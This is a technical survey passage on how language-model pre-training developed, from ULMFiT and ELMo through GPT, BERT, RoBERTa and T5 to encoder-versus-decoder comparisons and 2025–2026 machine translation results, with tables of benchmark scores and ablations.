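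On a smaller set of single-sentence reviews, pre-training the autoencoder on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews cut the error rate from 20.3% to 16.7%. An LSTM that received only word vectors trained on the Amazon reviews had an error rate of 23.3%, so the gain must have come from the recurrent weights. Ramachandran, Liu and Le extended the method to encoder-decoder models in *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016). They trained one language model on source-side text and another on target-side text, then used them to initialise the word vectors and first LSTM layers of the encoder and decoder.

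ELMo took a different approach and left the pre-trained weights fixed. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained one two-layer LSTM to predict the next word and another to predict the previous word, using about 30 million sentences. For each word $k$ in a new text, they joined the two networks' states at every layer $j$ into a vector $h_{k,j}$ and took a weighted sum:

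$$\text{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{L} s_j\, h_{k,j}$$

Layer 0 is the word's own vector, before any context. The weights $s_j$ sum to one, and both they and the scale $\gamma$ are learned separately for each task. The result goes into an existing model for the task as an extra input.

Adding ELMo improved strong models on all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tried. F1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, rose from 81.1 to 85.8. The smallest gain was 0.7 points, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. ELMo also beat CoVe, the vectors from McCann and colleagues' translation encoder. Replacing CoVe with ELMo in the McCann group's classifier raised accuracy on a five-way rating of film reviews from 53.7% to 54.7%.

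ELMo still required a specialised model for every task. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, returned to Dai and Le's approach and fine-tuned the whole network. They thought this approach had not caught on because fine-tuning tended to erase what the model had learned in pre-training. Their method, ULMFiT, first trained a three-layer LSTM to predict words in a 103-million-word Wikipedia corpus. It then continued this training on text from the target dataset, and finally added two new layers and trained the model to classify that text.

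To preserve what the model learned earlier, ULMFiT changes the lower layers more slowly. Each layer's learning rate is the rate of the layer above divided by 2.6, so if the last layer's rate is 0.01, the next two layers down have rates of about 0.0038 and 0.0015. Classifier training also starts with only the last layers and adds one lower layer after each pass through the data. On IMDb, ordinary fine-tuning of all the layers at once gave a validation error of 6.87%, while the full method gave 5.00%.

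Averaging a forward and a backward model cut the test error on IMDb to 4.6%, from a previous best of 5.9%. Pre-training on Wikipedia helped most when labelled examples were scarce. It cut the validation error from 10.67% to 5.69% on a dataset of about 5,500 questions, but only from 5.52% to 5.38% on one of 120,000 news articles. By early 2018, an ordinary LSTM with no attention could gain a good deal from pre-training and fine-tuning.

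### GPT

OpenAI released GPT in June 2018 with the paper *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues. GPT uses the decoder-only layout that Google had introduced a few months earlier in a model for writing Wikipedia articles. It has 12 layers with a causal mask, vectors of 768 numbers, 12 attention heads per layer and feed-forward networks 3,072 numbers wide. It uses a learned vector for each position instead of the sines and cosines used in the 2017 Transformer.

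In pre-training, GPT learns to predict each token $u_i$ from the $k$ tokens before it, by maximising

$$L_1 = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1})$$

Radford and colleagues trained GPT on 512-token stretches of text from BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books. They chose books because books contain long passages of continuous text. ELMo's training set was about the same size, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model could not learn from it how one sentence relates to the next.

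Fine-tuning adds a single output layer. It takes the vector $h$ that the last Transformer layer produces at the final token, multiplies it by a new matrix $W_y$ and applies a softmax to get a probability for each label. Radford and colleagues also kept the next-token task running during fine-tuning as an auxiliary loss. With $L_2$ for the log probability of the correct labels and $L_1$ now computed on the task's own text, fine-tuning maximises

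$$L_3 = L_2 + 0.5\,L_1$$

Many tasks involve more than one piece of text, and GPT had only ever processed continuous passages. Earlier systems dealt with this by building a special network for each task. Radford and colleagues rewrote the inputs instead. Take entailment, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. Suppose the first is "A man plays a guitar on stage" and the second is "A man makes music". GPT receives them as one sequence, with a separator token between them, again written as a bar:

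A man plays a guitar on stage | A man makes music

The sequence is placed between a start token and an end token. The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "music" can attend to "guitar" but not the other way around. The end token can attend to everything, so its vector can combine information from both sentences. Suppose multiplying this vector by $W_y$ gives scores of 2.0 for "follows", 0.5 for "neither" and −1.0 for "contradicts". The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. Fine-tuning adjusts the entire network to raise the probability of "follows".

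Fine-tuning adds only 4,608 weights here, to a model that has about 117 million. $W_y$ has 768 × 3 of them, and the vectors for the start, separator and end tokens have another 768 × 3.

In similarity tasks, the model predicts whether two sentences mean the same thing. The sentences have no natural order, so GPT processes the pair in both orders and adds the two final vectors before the output layer. In multiple-choice tasks, it processes a separate sequence for each answer, made up of the passage, the question, a separator and that answer. A softmax then turns the scores for these sequences into a probability for each answer.

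GPT set new records on nine of the twelve datasets Radford and colleagues tested it on, often beating systems designed for a single task. They attributed this partly to the Transformer, which they said has "a more structured memory for handling long-term dependencies in text" than a recurrent network. They believed LSTMs had limited Dai and Le's method and ULMFiT to short-range prediction.

### Pre-training and architecture in GPT's results

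Radford and colleagues tested the Transformer's role by pre-training and fine-tuning an LSTM in the same way. They also trained GPT's architecture on each task without pre-training. The table gives the average score on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and the scores on four of them. MNLI is an entailment task with sentences from varied sources. The model decides whether a sentence answers a question in QNLI, whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA, and how similar two sentences are in STS-B.

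| Model | Average | MNLI | QNLI | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74.7 | 81.8 | 88.1 | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT without the auxiliary loss | 75.0 | 81.1 | 86.9 | 47.9 | 83.2 |
| Pre-trained LSTM | 69.1 | 73.7 | 81.1 | 30.3 | 71.8 |
| Transformer without pre-training | 59.9 | 75.7 | 71.2 | 18.9 | 30.9 |

Removing pre-training lowered GPT's average score by 14.8 points, while replacing the Transformer with an LSTM lowered it by 5.6. STS-B accounts for over 40% of the first drop. Without STS-B, the drops would be 9.5 and 4.8 points, so removing pre-training still hurt about twice as much as changing the architecture. MNLI was an exception, as the Transformer without pre-training beat the pre-trained LSTM by two points. The auxiliary loss lowered the average slightly, although it helped on some of the larger datasets.

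Even the 5.6-point difference probably overstates the benefit of self-attention, because the LSTM had only one layer, of 2,048 units, while GPT had twelve. If the LSTM's inputs were vectors of 768 numbers, as in GPT, its layer had about 23 million weights, compared with 85 million in GPT's layers. ELMo's LSTMs had two layers and ULMFiT's had three, so a stronger recurrent model was available for the comparison. Radford and colleagues also didn't report results for an LSTM without pre-training, so their figures don't show whether a Transformer gains more from pre-training than an LSTM does.

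The GLUE tasks use single sentences or pairs of short texts, where an LSTM has little need to connect distant words, so the comparison also does not show that the Transformer's advantage came from connecting them better. As evidence that GPT could handle long-range dependencies, Radford and colleagues pointed to two other tests. RACE consists of questions about passages from English exams for Chinese school students, and GPT answered 59.0% correctly, compared with 53.3% for the best earlier system. In Story Cloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, GPT scored 86.5%, compared with the previous best of 77.6%.

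Those are large gains on tasks that require a model to process several sentences. But a question about a long passage may depend on one sentence or on general knowledge, and a model may recognise a plausible ending from the story's last line. Radford and colleagues didn't sort the questions by how far apart the relevant pieces of text were. They also didn't fine-tune the LSTM on either test, so GPT's advantage over the earlier systems could have come from its pre-training on books.

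Radford and colleagues did compare the Transformer with an LSTM during pre-training, using simple tricks to get answers without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, for example, they added the word "very" at the end and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The Transformer improved steadily at such tasks during pre-training, while the LSTM's results varied more. They took this as a sign that the Transformer's design helps with transfer. It may well help, but this observation, too, gives no evidence about distance.

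### BERT

In October 2018, Devlin, Chang and colleagues argued in *BERT* that GPT's causal mask limited it. A model needs the mask to write text, but when it classifies a sentence or finds an answer in a paragraph, the whole text is already available. BERT therefore uses the Transformer's encoder, in which every token can attend to every other. (GPT kept only the decoder, and Google's later T5 model kept both.) The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million weights. It is about the same size as GPT to make the two easy to compare. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million weights.

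Removing the causal mask makes ordinary next-token prediction useless as a training task, because the model could learn to copy the answer without learning anything about language. Suppose the model has to predict "chased" in "the cat chased the mouse". In the first layer, the vectors for "cat" and "mouse" can pick up information from "chased", and in the second layer the position being predicted can get that information from those vectors.

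BERT avoids this by hiding some of the words. Pre-training selects 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to recover the originals. It replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. For "chased", the model might receive a mask token, an unrelated word such as "apple", or "chased" itself, and the right answer is "chased" in every case.

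BERT uses the last two options because the mask token never appears in fine-tuning. If every selected token became a mask, the model might learn to build useful vectors only at masked positions. Because BERT might have to predict any of the ordinary words, it needs a good representation of all of them. In practice the exact split mattered little. Accuracy on MNLI after fine-tuning was 84.3% with masks in every case and 84.2% with the standard split. The mixture helped more when the pre-trained weights stayed frozen, raising F1 on finding names in news text from 94.0 to 94.9.

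BERT predicts only 15% of tokens, so it gets fewer training signals than GPT, which predicts all of them. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT learned slightly more slowly per step than a left-to-right model, but that its accuracy on MNLI was higher almost from the start.

BERT's second pre-training task is next-sentence prediction. Each input consists of two stretches of text. In half the inputs, the second stretch follows the first in the original text, and in the other half it comes from elsewhere in the training data. The model predicts whether the second follows the first, using the output vector at a special classification token that starts every input. A separator token divides the two texts, and BERT adds one of two learned vectors to each token's embedding to mark which text the token belongs to.

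In fine-tuning, BERT uses the same format for a pair of sentences or a question and a paragraph. Earlier models for sentence pairs, such as Parikh and colleagues', compared words across the two sentences in a separate cross-attention step. BERT puts both texts in one sequence, so self-attention in each layer compares words within and between them at the same time. In the guitar example, "music" and "guitar" can attend to each other in BERT, whereas in GPT only "music" can attend to "guitar".

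For classification, BERT needs one new matrix, applied to the vector at the classification token. For SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of the paragraph, it needs two new vectors, $S$ and $E$. With $T_i$ for BERT's output at token $i$, the probability that the answer starts there is

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(S\cdot T_i)}{\sum_j \exp(S\cdot T_j)}$$

The same formula, with $E$ in place of $S$, gives the end. The model then outputs the start $i$ and end $j$ with the highest total $S\cdot T_i + E\cdot T_j$, where $j \geq i$.

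### BERT's results and ablations

BERT-base beat GPT on every GLUE task that Devlin and colleagues reported, and BERT-large scored higher still. The table gives the average score and the scores on three tasks, with the number of training examples in brackets. RTE is another entailment task. GPT's average differs from the 74.7 above mainly because Devlin and colleagues counted MNLI's two test sets separately.

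| Model | Average | MNLI (392,000) | CoLA (8,500) | RTE (2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with ELMo and attention | 71.0 | 76.4 | 36.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT | 75.1 | 82.1 | 45.4 | 56.0 |
| BERT-base | 79.6 | 84.6 | 52.1 | 66.4 |
| BERT-large | 82.1 | 86.7 | 60.5 | 70.1 |

The gains were largest on small datasets. On RTE, GPT had done no better than the LSTM with ELMo, while BERT-large scored 14 points higher than GPT. Devlin and colleagues had not expected such large models to help with so few examples. They suggested that fine-tuning makes this possible because nearly all the weights are already trained and each task adds only a few new ones.

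GPT and BERT-base have the same size and nearly the same layers, but their training differed in more than the mask. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, compared with GPT's 0.8 billion words from books. Both trained for a million steps, but each of BERT's steps covered four times as many words. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained further versions of BERT-base on BERT's data, changing only the pre-training task. They compared the versions' scores on development data for several tasks, including MRPC, which involves judging whether two sentences are paraphrases.

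| Pre-training of BERT-base | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words and next sentence | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Hidden words only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Left to right only | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 77.8 |
| Left to right, LSTM added in fine-tuning | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

The left-to-right version is essentially GPT with BERT's data and input format. It scored 77.8 on SQuAD, ten points below the version that learned from hidden words, because it had to predict whether a word begins the answer without access to the words after it. To make the comparison fairer, Devlin and colleagues added an untrained LSTM that reads in both directions on top of the left-to-right model and trained it during fine-tuning. This raised the score to 84.9, closing about 70% of the gap, so most of the deficit came from the lack of later context in the model's output.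 The remaining three points may reflect the advantage of using context from both sides in every layer.

The left-to-right model was less than two points behind on MNLI and QNLI. Its MNLI score of 82.1 was also close to GPT's test score, although it was pre-trained on four times as much text as GPT. This fits Devlin and colleagues' conclusion that most of BERT's improvement over GPT came from its pre-training tasks and its use of context on both sides of a word.

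Model size also had a strong effect. With the same pre-training, accuracy on MNLI rose from 77.9% with three layers to 84.4% with twelve and 86.6% in BERT-large, a larger difference than between any two training methods in the table above.

On one task, finding names in news text, BERT did almost as well without fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues froze BERT-base and fed the outputs of its top four layers into an LSTM, an approach similar to ELMo's. This scored 96.1 F1 on development data, compared with 96.4 for fine-tuning the whole model.

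All of these models used self-attention, even where LSTMs were added on top, and Devlin and colleagues didn't train a recurrent network to recover hidden words for comparison. The ablations therefore don't show whether BERT needed self-attention. Pre-training also gave BERT limited exposure to distant text. Because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, the team used sequences of only 128 tokens for 90% of the steps and 512 for the rest.

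### RoBERTa and next-sentence prediction

In Devlin and colleagues' ablation, next-sentence prediction added 3.5 points on QNLI and less elsewhere. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) repeated BERT's pre-training in *RoBERTa* and got a different result. They compared four ways of filling the input, keeping the number of tokens per training step about the same. Each score is the median of five runs. SQuAD 2.0 is a harder version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer, and in SST-2, the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive.

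| Input | Next-sentence task | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long segments | Yes | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 64.2 |
| Two single sentences | Yes | 76.2 | 82.9 | 92.1 | 63.0 |
| Continuous text, may cross documents | No | 79.1 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 64.8 |
| Continuous text from one document | No | 79.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 65.6 |

Training without next-sentence prediction matched or slightly beat training with it on everything except SST-2, where the differences were small. Liu and colleagues suggested that the results disagreed because Devlin and colleagues may have dropped the task but kept its input format, in which half the inputs join two unrelated texts. The model would then have been hurt by the broken-up text without benefiting from the extra task.

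Liu and colleagues thought models pre-trained on single sentences did worse because the models could not learn from distant context. That probably explains some of the loss, but scores also fell by 0.8 points on SST-2, where each input is one sentence, compared with 1.2 points on RACE, which has long passages. If distance were the whole explanation, the difference between the two losses should have been larger.

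Liu and colleagues concluded that the original BERT was badly undertrained. They trained RoBERTa, their version of BERT-large, for longer, in bigger batches and on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, always with full-length sequences. It scored 88.5 on GLUE's public leaderboard, where BERT-large had scored 80.5, and matched or beat every model published since BERT. Its architecture was still an ordinary Transformer encoder, so better training could produce much of the improvement that had seemed to come from new model designs after BERT.

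### Three architectures with the same pre-training

Comparisons between the best-known models give little information about architecture. In *On the comparability of pre-trained language models*, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020) collected the resources used for each model and concluded that the effects of design, data and computation could not be fully separated. ULMFiT, an LSTM, had an estimated 33 million weights and was trained on 0.18 gigabytes of text. BERT-large, a Transformer, had ten times as many weights and about 70 times as much text, so it should have done better than ULMFiT even if the two architectures were equally effective.

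A fairer test had already appeared in August 2018, in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* by Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), the group that had introduced ELMo. They pre-trained LSTMs, a Transformer and a convolutional network on the same 30 million sentences. Each model consisted of a forward and a backward network, and the group aimed to make the models roughly equal at predicting words. They then froze the weights and used the vectors as ELMo does, in existing models for four tasks, including semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom. The GloVe row shows the task models' results with ordinary word vectors.

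| Pre-trained network | Perplexity | Weights (millions) | MNLI | Role labelling | Parsing | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GloVe vectors) | – | – | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 39.7 | 76 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 37.5 | 151 | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 40.7 | 38 | 79.4 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Convolutional, 16 layers | 44.5 | 67 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

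The LSTMs did best on all four tasks, but the Transformer was never more than 0.7 points behind the better LSTM. On every task, the LSTMs and the Transformer improved on GloVe by more than they differed from one another, which agrees with GPT's ablations on the importance of pre-training. The results don't agree with those ablations on the Transformer's superiority, since its lead disappeared when the LSTM had two or four layers instead of one.

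The comparison favoured the LSTMs in some respects. The Transformer had half as many weights as the smaller LSTM and a quarter as many as the larger one (not counting the layers that turn characters into word vectors). The task models also contained LSTMs, which could add context that a pre-trained network had missed. Since the pre-trained weights stayed frozen, the results may not carry over to fine-tuning. However, the Transformer was the standard base design from 2017, not a weakened version.

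The training sentences were in random order, so none of the networks could learn links between sentences, and any advantage of the Transformer at that distance would not appear. Peters and colleagues did test a longer-range relation within sentences, using 904 sentences that contain a pronoun and the noun it refers to. They checked whether the pronoun's vector was more similar to that noun's vector than to those of other earlier nouns that agreed with the pronoun in number. The best layers of the networks identified the right noun 52% to 57% of the time, and the Transformer did best. Always choosing the first noun that agreed in number would have scored 47%, and a specialised system scored 64%.

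This supports the idea that self-attention represents such relations better, but only modestly, because the LSTMs were at most five points behind and Peters and colleagues didn't break the results down by distance. In all the architectures, the upper layers were better at this task than the lower ones, which mostly recorded local grammar.

The Transformer's clearest advantage was speed. It processed a 20-word sentence in 12 milliseconds and a batch of 64 such sentences in 22, while the two-layer LSTM took 44 and 66. Some of this difference arose because the LSTM's code was not well optimised for GPUs. Peters and colleagues pointed out that faster networks could learn from much more text, and left open how much the results would improve with larger models and more data. The GPT and BERT teams explored that question with Transformers, but neither trained an LSTM of similar size on the same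 text.

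## Encoder, decoder or both, 2019–2026

GPT kept only the decoder of the 2017 Transformer, and BERT kept only the encoder. In 2019 a Google team recombined the two halves in a model called T5 and found that the original design still did best after fine-tuning. Most large language models since then have been decoder-only anyway, in large part because of prompting, which arrived with GPT's successors.

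### Three attention masks

An attention mask determines which tokens each token can attend to. The matrices below show masks for the translation "le chat | the cat", treated as one sequence of five tokens with the bar as a separator. A 1 means that the row's token can attend to the column's token.

$$\text{full: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad \text{causal: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad \text{prefix: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

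BERT uses the full mask, and GPT uses the causal mask. The prefix mask is full over the input and causal over the output. It allows three connections that the causal mask blocks, such as the one from "le" to "chat", so the model can attend to the whole input in both directions and still generate its output one token at a time.

An encoder-decoder allows the same connections as the prefix mask, but its two halves have separate weights, and the output tokens get information about the input through cross-attention to the encoder's last layer.

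### T5

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, compared these layouts under the same conditions. Their model, T5, takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, with a few words at the start of the input to name the task. It therefore doesn't need a new output layer for each kind of task, as GPT and BERT did. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", it should write "Das ist gut." On an entailment task, it writes "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". For STS-B, where the answer is a similarity score from 1 to 5, it writes the score rounded to the nearest 0.2, so 2.57 becomes "2.6".

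The team pre-trained T5 on C4, about 750 gigabytes of cleaned-up English web text. The main training task, denoising, adapts BERT's task of predicting hidden words to a model that generates text. It removes 15% of the tokens at random and replaces each run of removed tokens with one placeholder. If "the cat chased the mouse across the kitchen floor" loses "cat chased" and "kitchen", the input is "the X the mouse across the Y floor" and the correct output is "X cat chased Y kitchen Z", where Z marks the end.

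Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models are hard to compare fairly because they can't match in both size and computation. T5's encoder and decoder have 12 layers each. Input tokens pass through the encoder's layers and output tokens through the decoder's. In a 12-layer decoder-only model, input and output tokens all pass through the same 12 layers. Each token goes through 12 layers in both models, so the amount of computation is about the same, but the encoder-decoder has two sets of weights. Raffel and colleagues measured nearly identical training speeds for the two.

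They therefore included one encoder-decoder whose halves share a set of weights, and another with only six layers in each half, which takes half the computation. The table shows scores after fine-tuning on each task. The SQuAD column gives the percentage of answers that match exactly. The last two columns are for models trained to predict the next token instead of filling gaps.

| Layout | Weights (millions) | GLUE | SQuAD | EN–DE BLEU | GLUE, next token | SQuAD, next token |
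|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 220 | 83.28 | 80.88 | 26.98 | 79.56 | 76.02 |
| Same, shared weights | 110 | 82.81 | 80.63 | 26.72 | 79.60 | 76.35 |
| Same, half the layers | 110 | 80.88 | 77.59 | 26.38 | 78.67 | 75.32 |
| Decoder, prefix mask | 110 | 81.82 | 78.94 | 26.43 | 79.68 | 76.87 |
| Decoder, causal mask | 110 | 74.70 | 61.14 | 25.09 | 73.78 | 53.81 |

The encoder-decoder with denoising scored highest on every task, but its extra weights contributed little to its lead. Sharing weights between the encoder and decoder lowered the score by 0.5 points on GLUE and 0.3 on SQuAD, not much more than the variation between repeated runs. Changing from a causal to a prefix mask had a much larger effect, adding 7 points on GLUE and 18 on SQuAD with the same number of weights and the same amount of computation. Devlin and colleagues had seen a similar drop on SQuAD when they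 trained BERT from left to right.

The remaining step, from the prefix mask to the encoder-decoder with shared weights, added 1.0 points on GLUE and 1.7 on SQuAD. Raffel and colleagues took this as a sign that explicit cross-attention helps. However, with next-token pre-training, the prefix model scored slightly higher on both tests, so the benefit seems to depend on the pre-training task.

Translation gained least from pre-training. Without it, the encoder-decoder's GLUE score fell by 17 points to 66.22, but its English-to-French score barely changed, at 39.77 BLEU compared with 39.82. The French dataset was large enough to learn from directly, and the pre-training text was in English. On English to Romanian, which had less data, pre-training raised the score from 24.04 to 27.65.

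### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

T5 still needed fine-tuning for each task. OpenAI's GPT-2, a decoder-only model from 2019, showed that a language model could do some tasks without fine-tuning. To get a summary, a user adds "TL;DR:" to the end of an article and lets the model continue, because on the internet a short summary usually follows those letters. GPT-3, from 2020, made much more use of examples in the prompt. Given "cheese = fromage, bread = pain, milk =", a good language model should continue with "lait". Its weights don't change, so it has to pick up the task from the context. Later research traced part of this ability to attention heads that copy earlier patterns.

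Fine-tuning requires labelled examples, a training run and usually a separate copy of the model for each task. A prompt requires none of these, and anyone who can type can write one. By 2022, most record-breaking language models reported only results from prompting, according to Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*

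Prompting suits a causal decoder because a prompt is a text to continue, which is all the model has been trained to do, whereas a model trained on denoising has learned to fill gaps. Wang and colleagues prompted partly trained models without further training, using a collection of tests where guessing gives about 33%. The models trained on denoising scored between 34.6% and 37.8%, and those trained to predict the next token scored between 39.6% and 42.4%.

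### Before and after multitask fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of layouts yet. They trained six models, one for each suitable pairing of layout and training task, on 168 billion tokens of C4. The decoder-only models had 4.8 billion weights and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, which made the computation about equal. They then fine-tuned each model on many tasks written as prompts and tested it, mostly on new tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

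They used two collections of tests. EAI-Eval has 31 datasets, with prompts modelled on those for GPT-3. T0-Eval has 11 datasets, nearly all of which are also in EAI-Eval, with several differently worded prompts for each. The "signal" column gives the share of tokens the model has to predict during pre-training.

| Layout | Pre-training task | Signal | EAI-Eval before (%) | EAI-Eval after (%) | T0-Eval after (%) |
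|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, causal | Next token | 100% | 44.2 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Decoder, prefix | Next token after a prefix | 50% | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Next token after a prefix | 50% | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Decoder, causal | Denoising | 18% | – | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Decoder, prefix | Denoising | 18% | – | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Denoising | 18% | – | 51.3 | 60.6 |
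| Guessing | – | – | 32.9 | 32.9 | 41.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the causal decoder did best on EAI-Eval, and no model did much better than guessing on T0-Eval. After fine-tuning, the encoder-decoder trained on denoising came first on both. But the other encoder-decoder came last on both, so the training task mattered at least as much as the layout, and these results don't show that one layout is better in general.

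The winning encoder-decoder led the standard causal decoder by 9 points on T0-Eval but by less than one point on EAI-Eval. Wang and colleagues found that the datasets in T0-Eval happen to suit encoder-decoders, while causal decoders did much better on the rest of EAI-Eval, largely because of LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word. The encoder-decoder also used twice as much memory.

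A decoder's attention mask can be changed after pre-training. Wang and colleagues switched the trained causal decoder to a prefix mask and trained it on denoising for another 51 billion tokens. After multitask fine-tuning, it scored 52.3% on EAI-Eval and 54.9% on T0-Eval, compared with 51.3% and 52.1% for a causal decoder trained on next-token prediction for the same number of additional tokens. The conversion took less than a third of the tokens needed to train a prefix decoder on denoising from scratch, and it left the original causal model available for writing text.

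### Why decoders became the standard

Researchers built fewer encoder-decoders than these results would have justified. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, attribute the shift to decoder-only models mostly to the success of the GPT models, not to any failing of the encoder-decoder design. Decoder-only models also had practical advantages.

One advantage of a causal decoder is that it learns from more predictions per sequence. With a sequence of 626 tokens, the length Wang and colleagues used, it makes 626 predictions, compared with about 313 for a prefix decoder and about 114 for a denoising model. More predictions help a model used straight after pre-training, though they don't guarantee a better one, as the denoising results show.

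Decoder-only models can also reuse earlier computation. To write a new token, a decoder needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Under a causal mask these never depend on later tokens, so the program can compute them once and store them. Suppose a chat has reached 2,000 tokens and the user adds a message of 50. A causal decoder processes only the 50 new tokens. If an encoder reads the conversation, the first 2,000 tokens can attend to the new message, which changes their vectors, so the encoder has to process all 2,050. An encoder-decoder can reuse stored keys and values within one answer, but it loses much of the saving between turns.

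Chat also has no natural boundary between input and output, since each answer becomes part of the input for the next. A causal decoder treats instructions, questions and answers as one growing text, while an encoder-decoder needs a rule for which parts go into the encoder and which into the decoder.

Larger models may have reduced the disadvantage of choosing a decoder. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) notes a finding from the work on PaLM, Google's very large decoder-only model, that the gap between the two layouts could shrink as decoders grew.

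### The case for encoders and encoder-decoders

Zhang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, gave the encoder-decoder the improvements made to decoder-only models since T5, including a newer way to encode positions. They trained both layouts at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion weights, on 1.6 trillion tokens. Unlike Raffel's and Wang's groups, they matched the number of weights rather than the computation. At the largest size, the decoder-only model had 32 layers and the encoder-decoder had 14 in each half, so each token passed through fewer than half as many layers in the encoder-decoder.

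With the same number of weights, the decoder-only models had better perplexity than the encoder-decoders but took about twice the computation to train. As the models grew, both layouts improved with added computation at almost the same rate. The decoder-only models were usually better for a given training budget. They were also far better at following prompts straight after pre-training, even when perplexity was similar, as with the 8-billion-weight encoder-decoder and the 4-billion-weight decoder.

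After fine-tuning on a large collection of instructions, the encoder-decoders caught up with the decoder-only models on the average of 13 kinds of task, and sometimes did better, with much less computation per answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the decoder-only models had led earlier mostly because next-token training closely matches the way the tests work. When they let the decoder-only models attend in both directions over the input during fine-tuning, those models also improved a lot, and beat the encoder-decoders on tests without examples. This agrees with the T5 comparison in showing that much of an encoder's value comes from its mask. The encoder-decoders still gave the best quality for the computation they used.

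The two layouts also behaved differently on texts longer than the 2,048 tokens they had trained on. The decoder-only models' perplexity stayed fairly steady up to about 4,096 tokens and then rose sharply, most of all in the largest models. The encoder-decoders declined more gradually, although they often did worse on shorter texts. Further into a long text, the decoder-only models gave less of their attention to the current token and the four before it. This may partly explain why they did worse at long range, but Zhang and colleagues left the cause open.

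In 2025, Google also converted the decoder-only Gemma 2 models into encoder-decoders, called T5Gemma, by starting from their trained weights and training them further. T5Gemma 2, released later that year, accepts images as well as text.

Encoders on their own remain useful for classifying and searching text, because these tasks don't require writing any. ModernBERT, released in December 2024, updated BERT's design and accepts 8,192 tokens at once, up from BERT's 512. The Ettin models of 2025 allow a cleaner comparison of encoders and decoders, because their developers trained both in matching sizes on the same data. The encoders were better at classification and search, and the decoders were better at writing. On MNLI, the entailment task, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion parameters, even after the decoder had received extra training as an encoder.

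### Translation today

General-purpose language models now lead in machine translation, the task for which Vaswani and colleagues built the Transformer. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) assesses 60 systems in the 2025 WMT competition, 24 of which the organisers added. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won most often in the human evaluation. Lingohub, a localisation company, counts it in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. Dranch (2025), one of the organisers, reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that large language models beat the dedicated translation engines, including DeepL, Yandex and Google Translate, in every part of the competition.

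The entries to the 2026 competition show the same shift. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists many systems built from language models, several of which combine multiple models, and one that still relies on dictionaries and hand-written rules. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that covered all 23 translation directions. The system prompts a language model to refine its translation repeatedly, which produces a series of candidates. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best.

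*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent's Hunyuan team, compares many current systems on 20 of that year's language pairs. Language models scored the systems from 0 to 100. The first column averages the scores from a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, and the second shows the scores from an OpenAI model. "Reasoning" means the system works through the problem in text before it answers.

| System | DeepSeek and Qwen judges | OpenAI judge |
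|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, reasoning | 91.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, reasoning | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude-Opus-5.5, reasoning | 89.2 | 81.3 |
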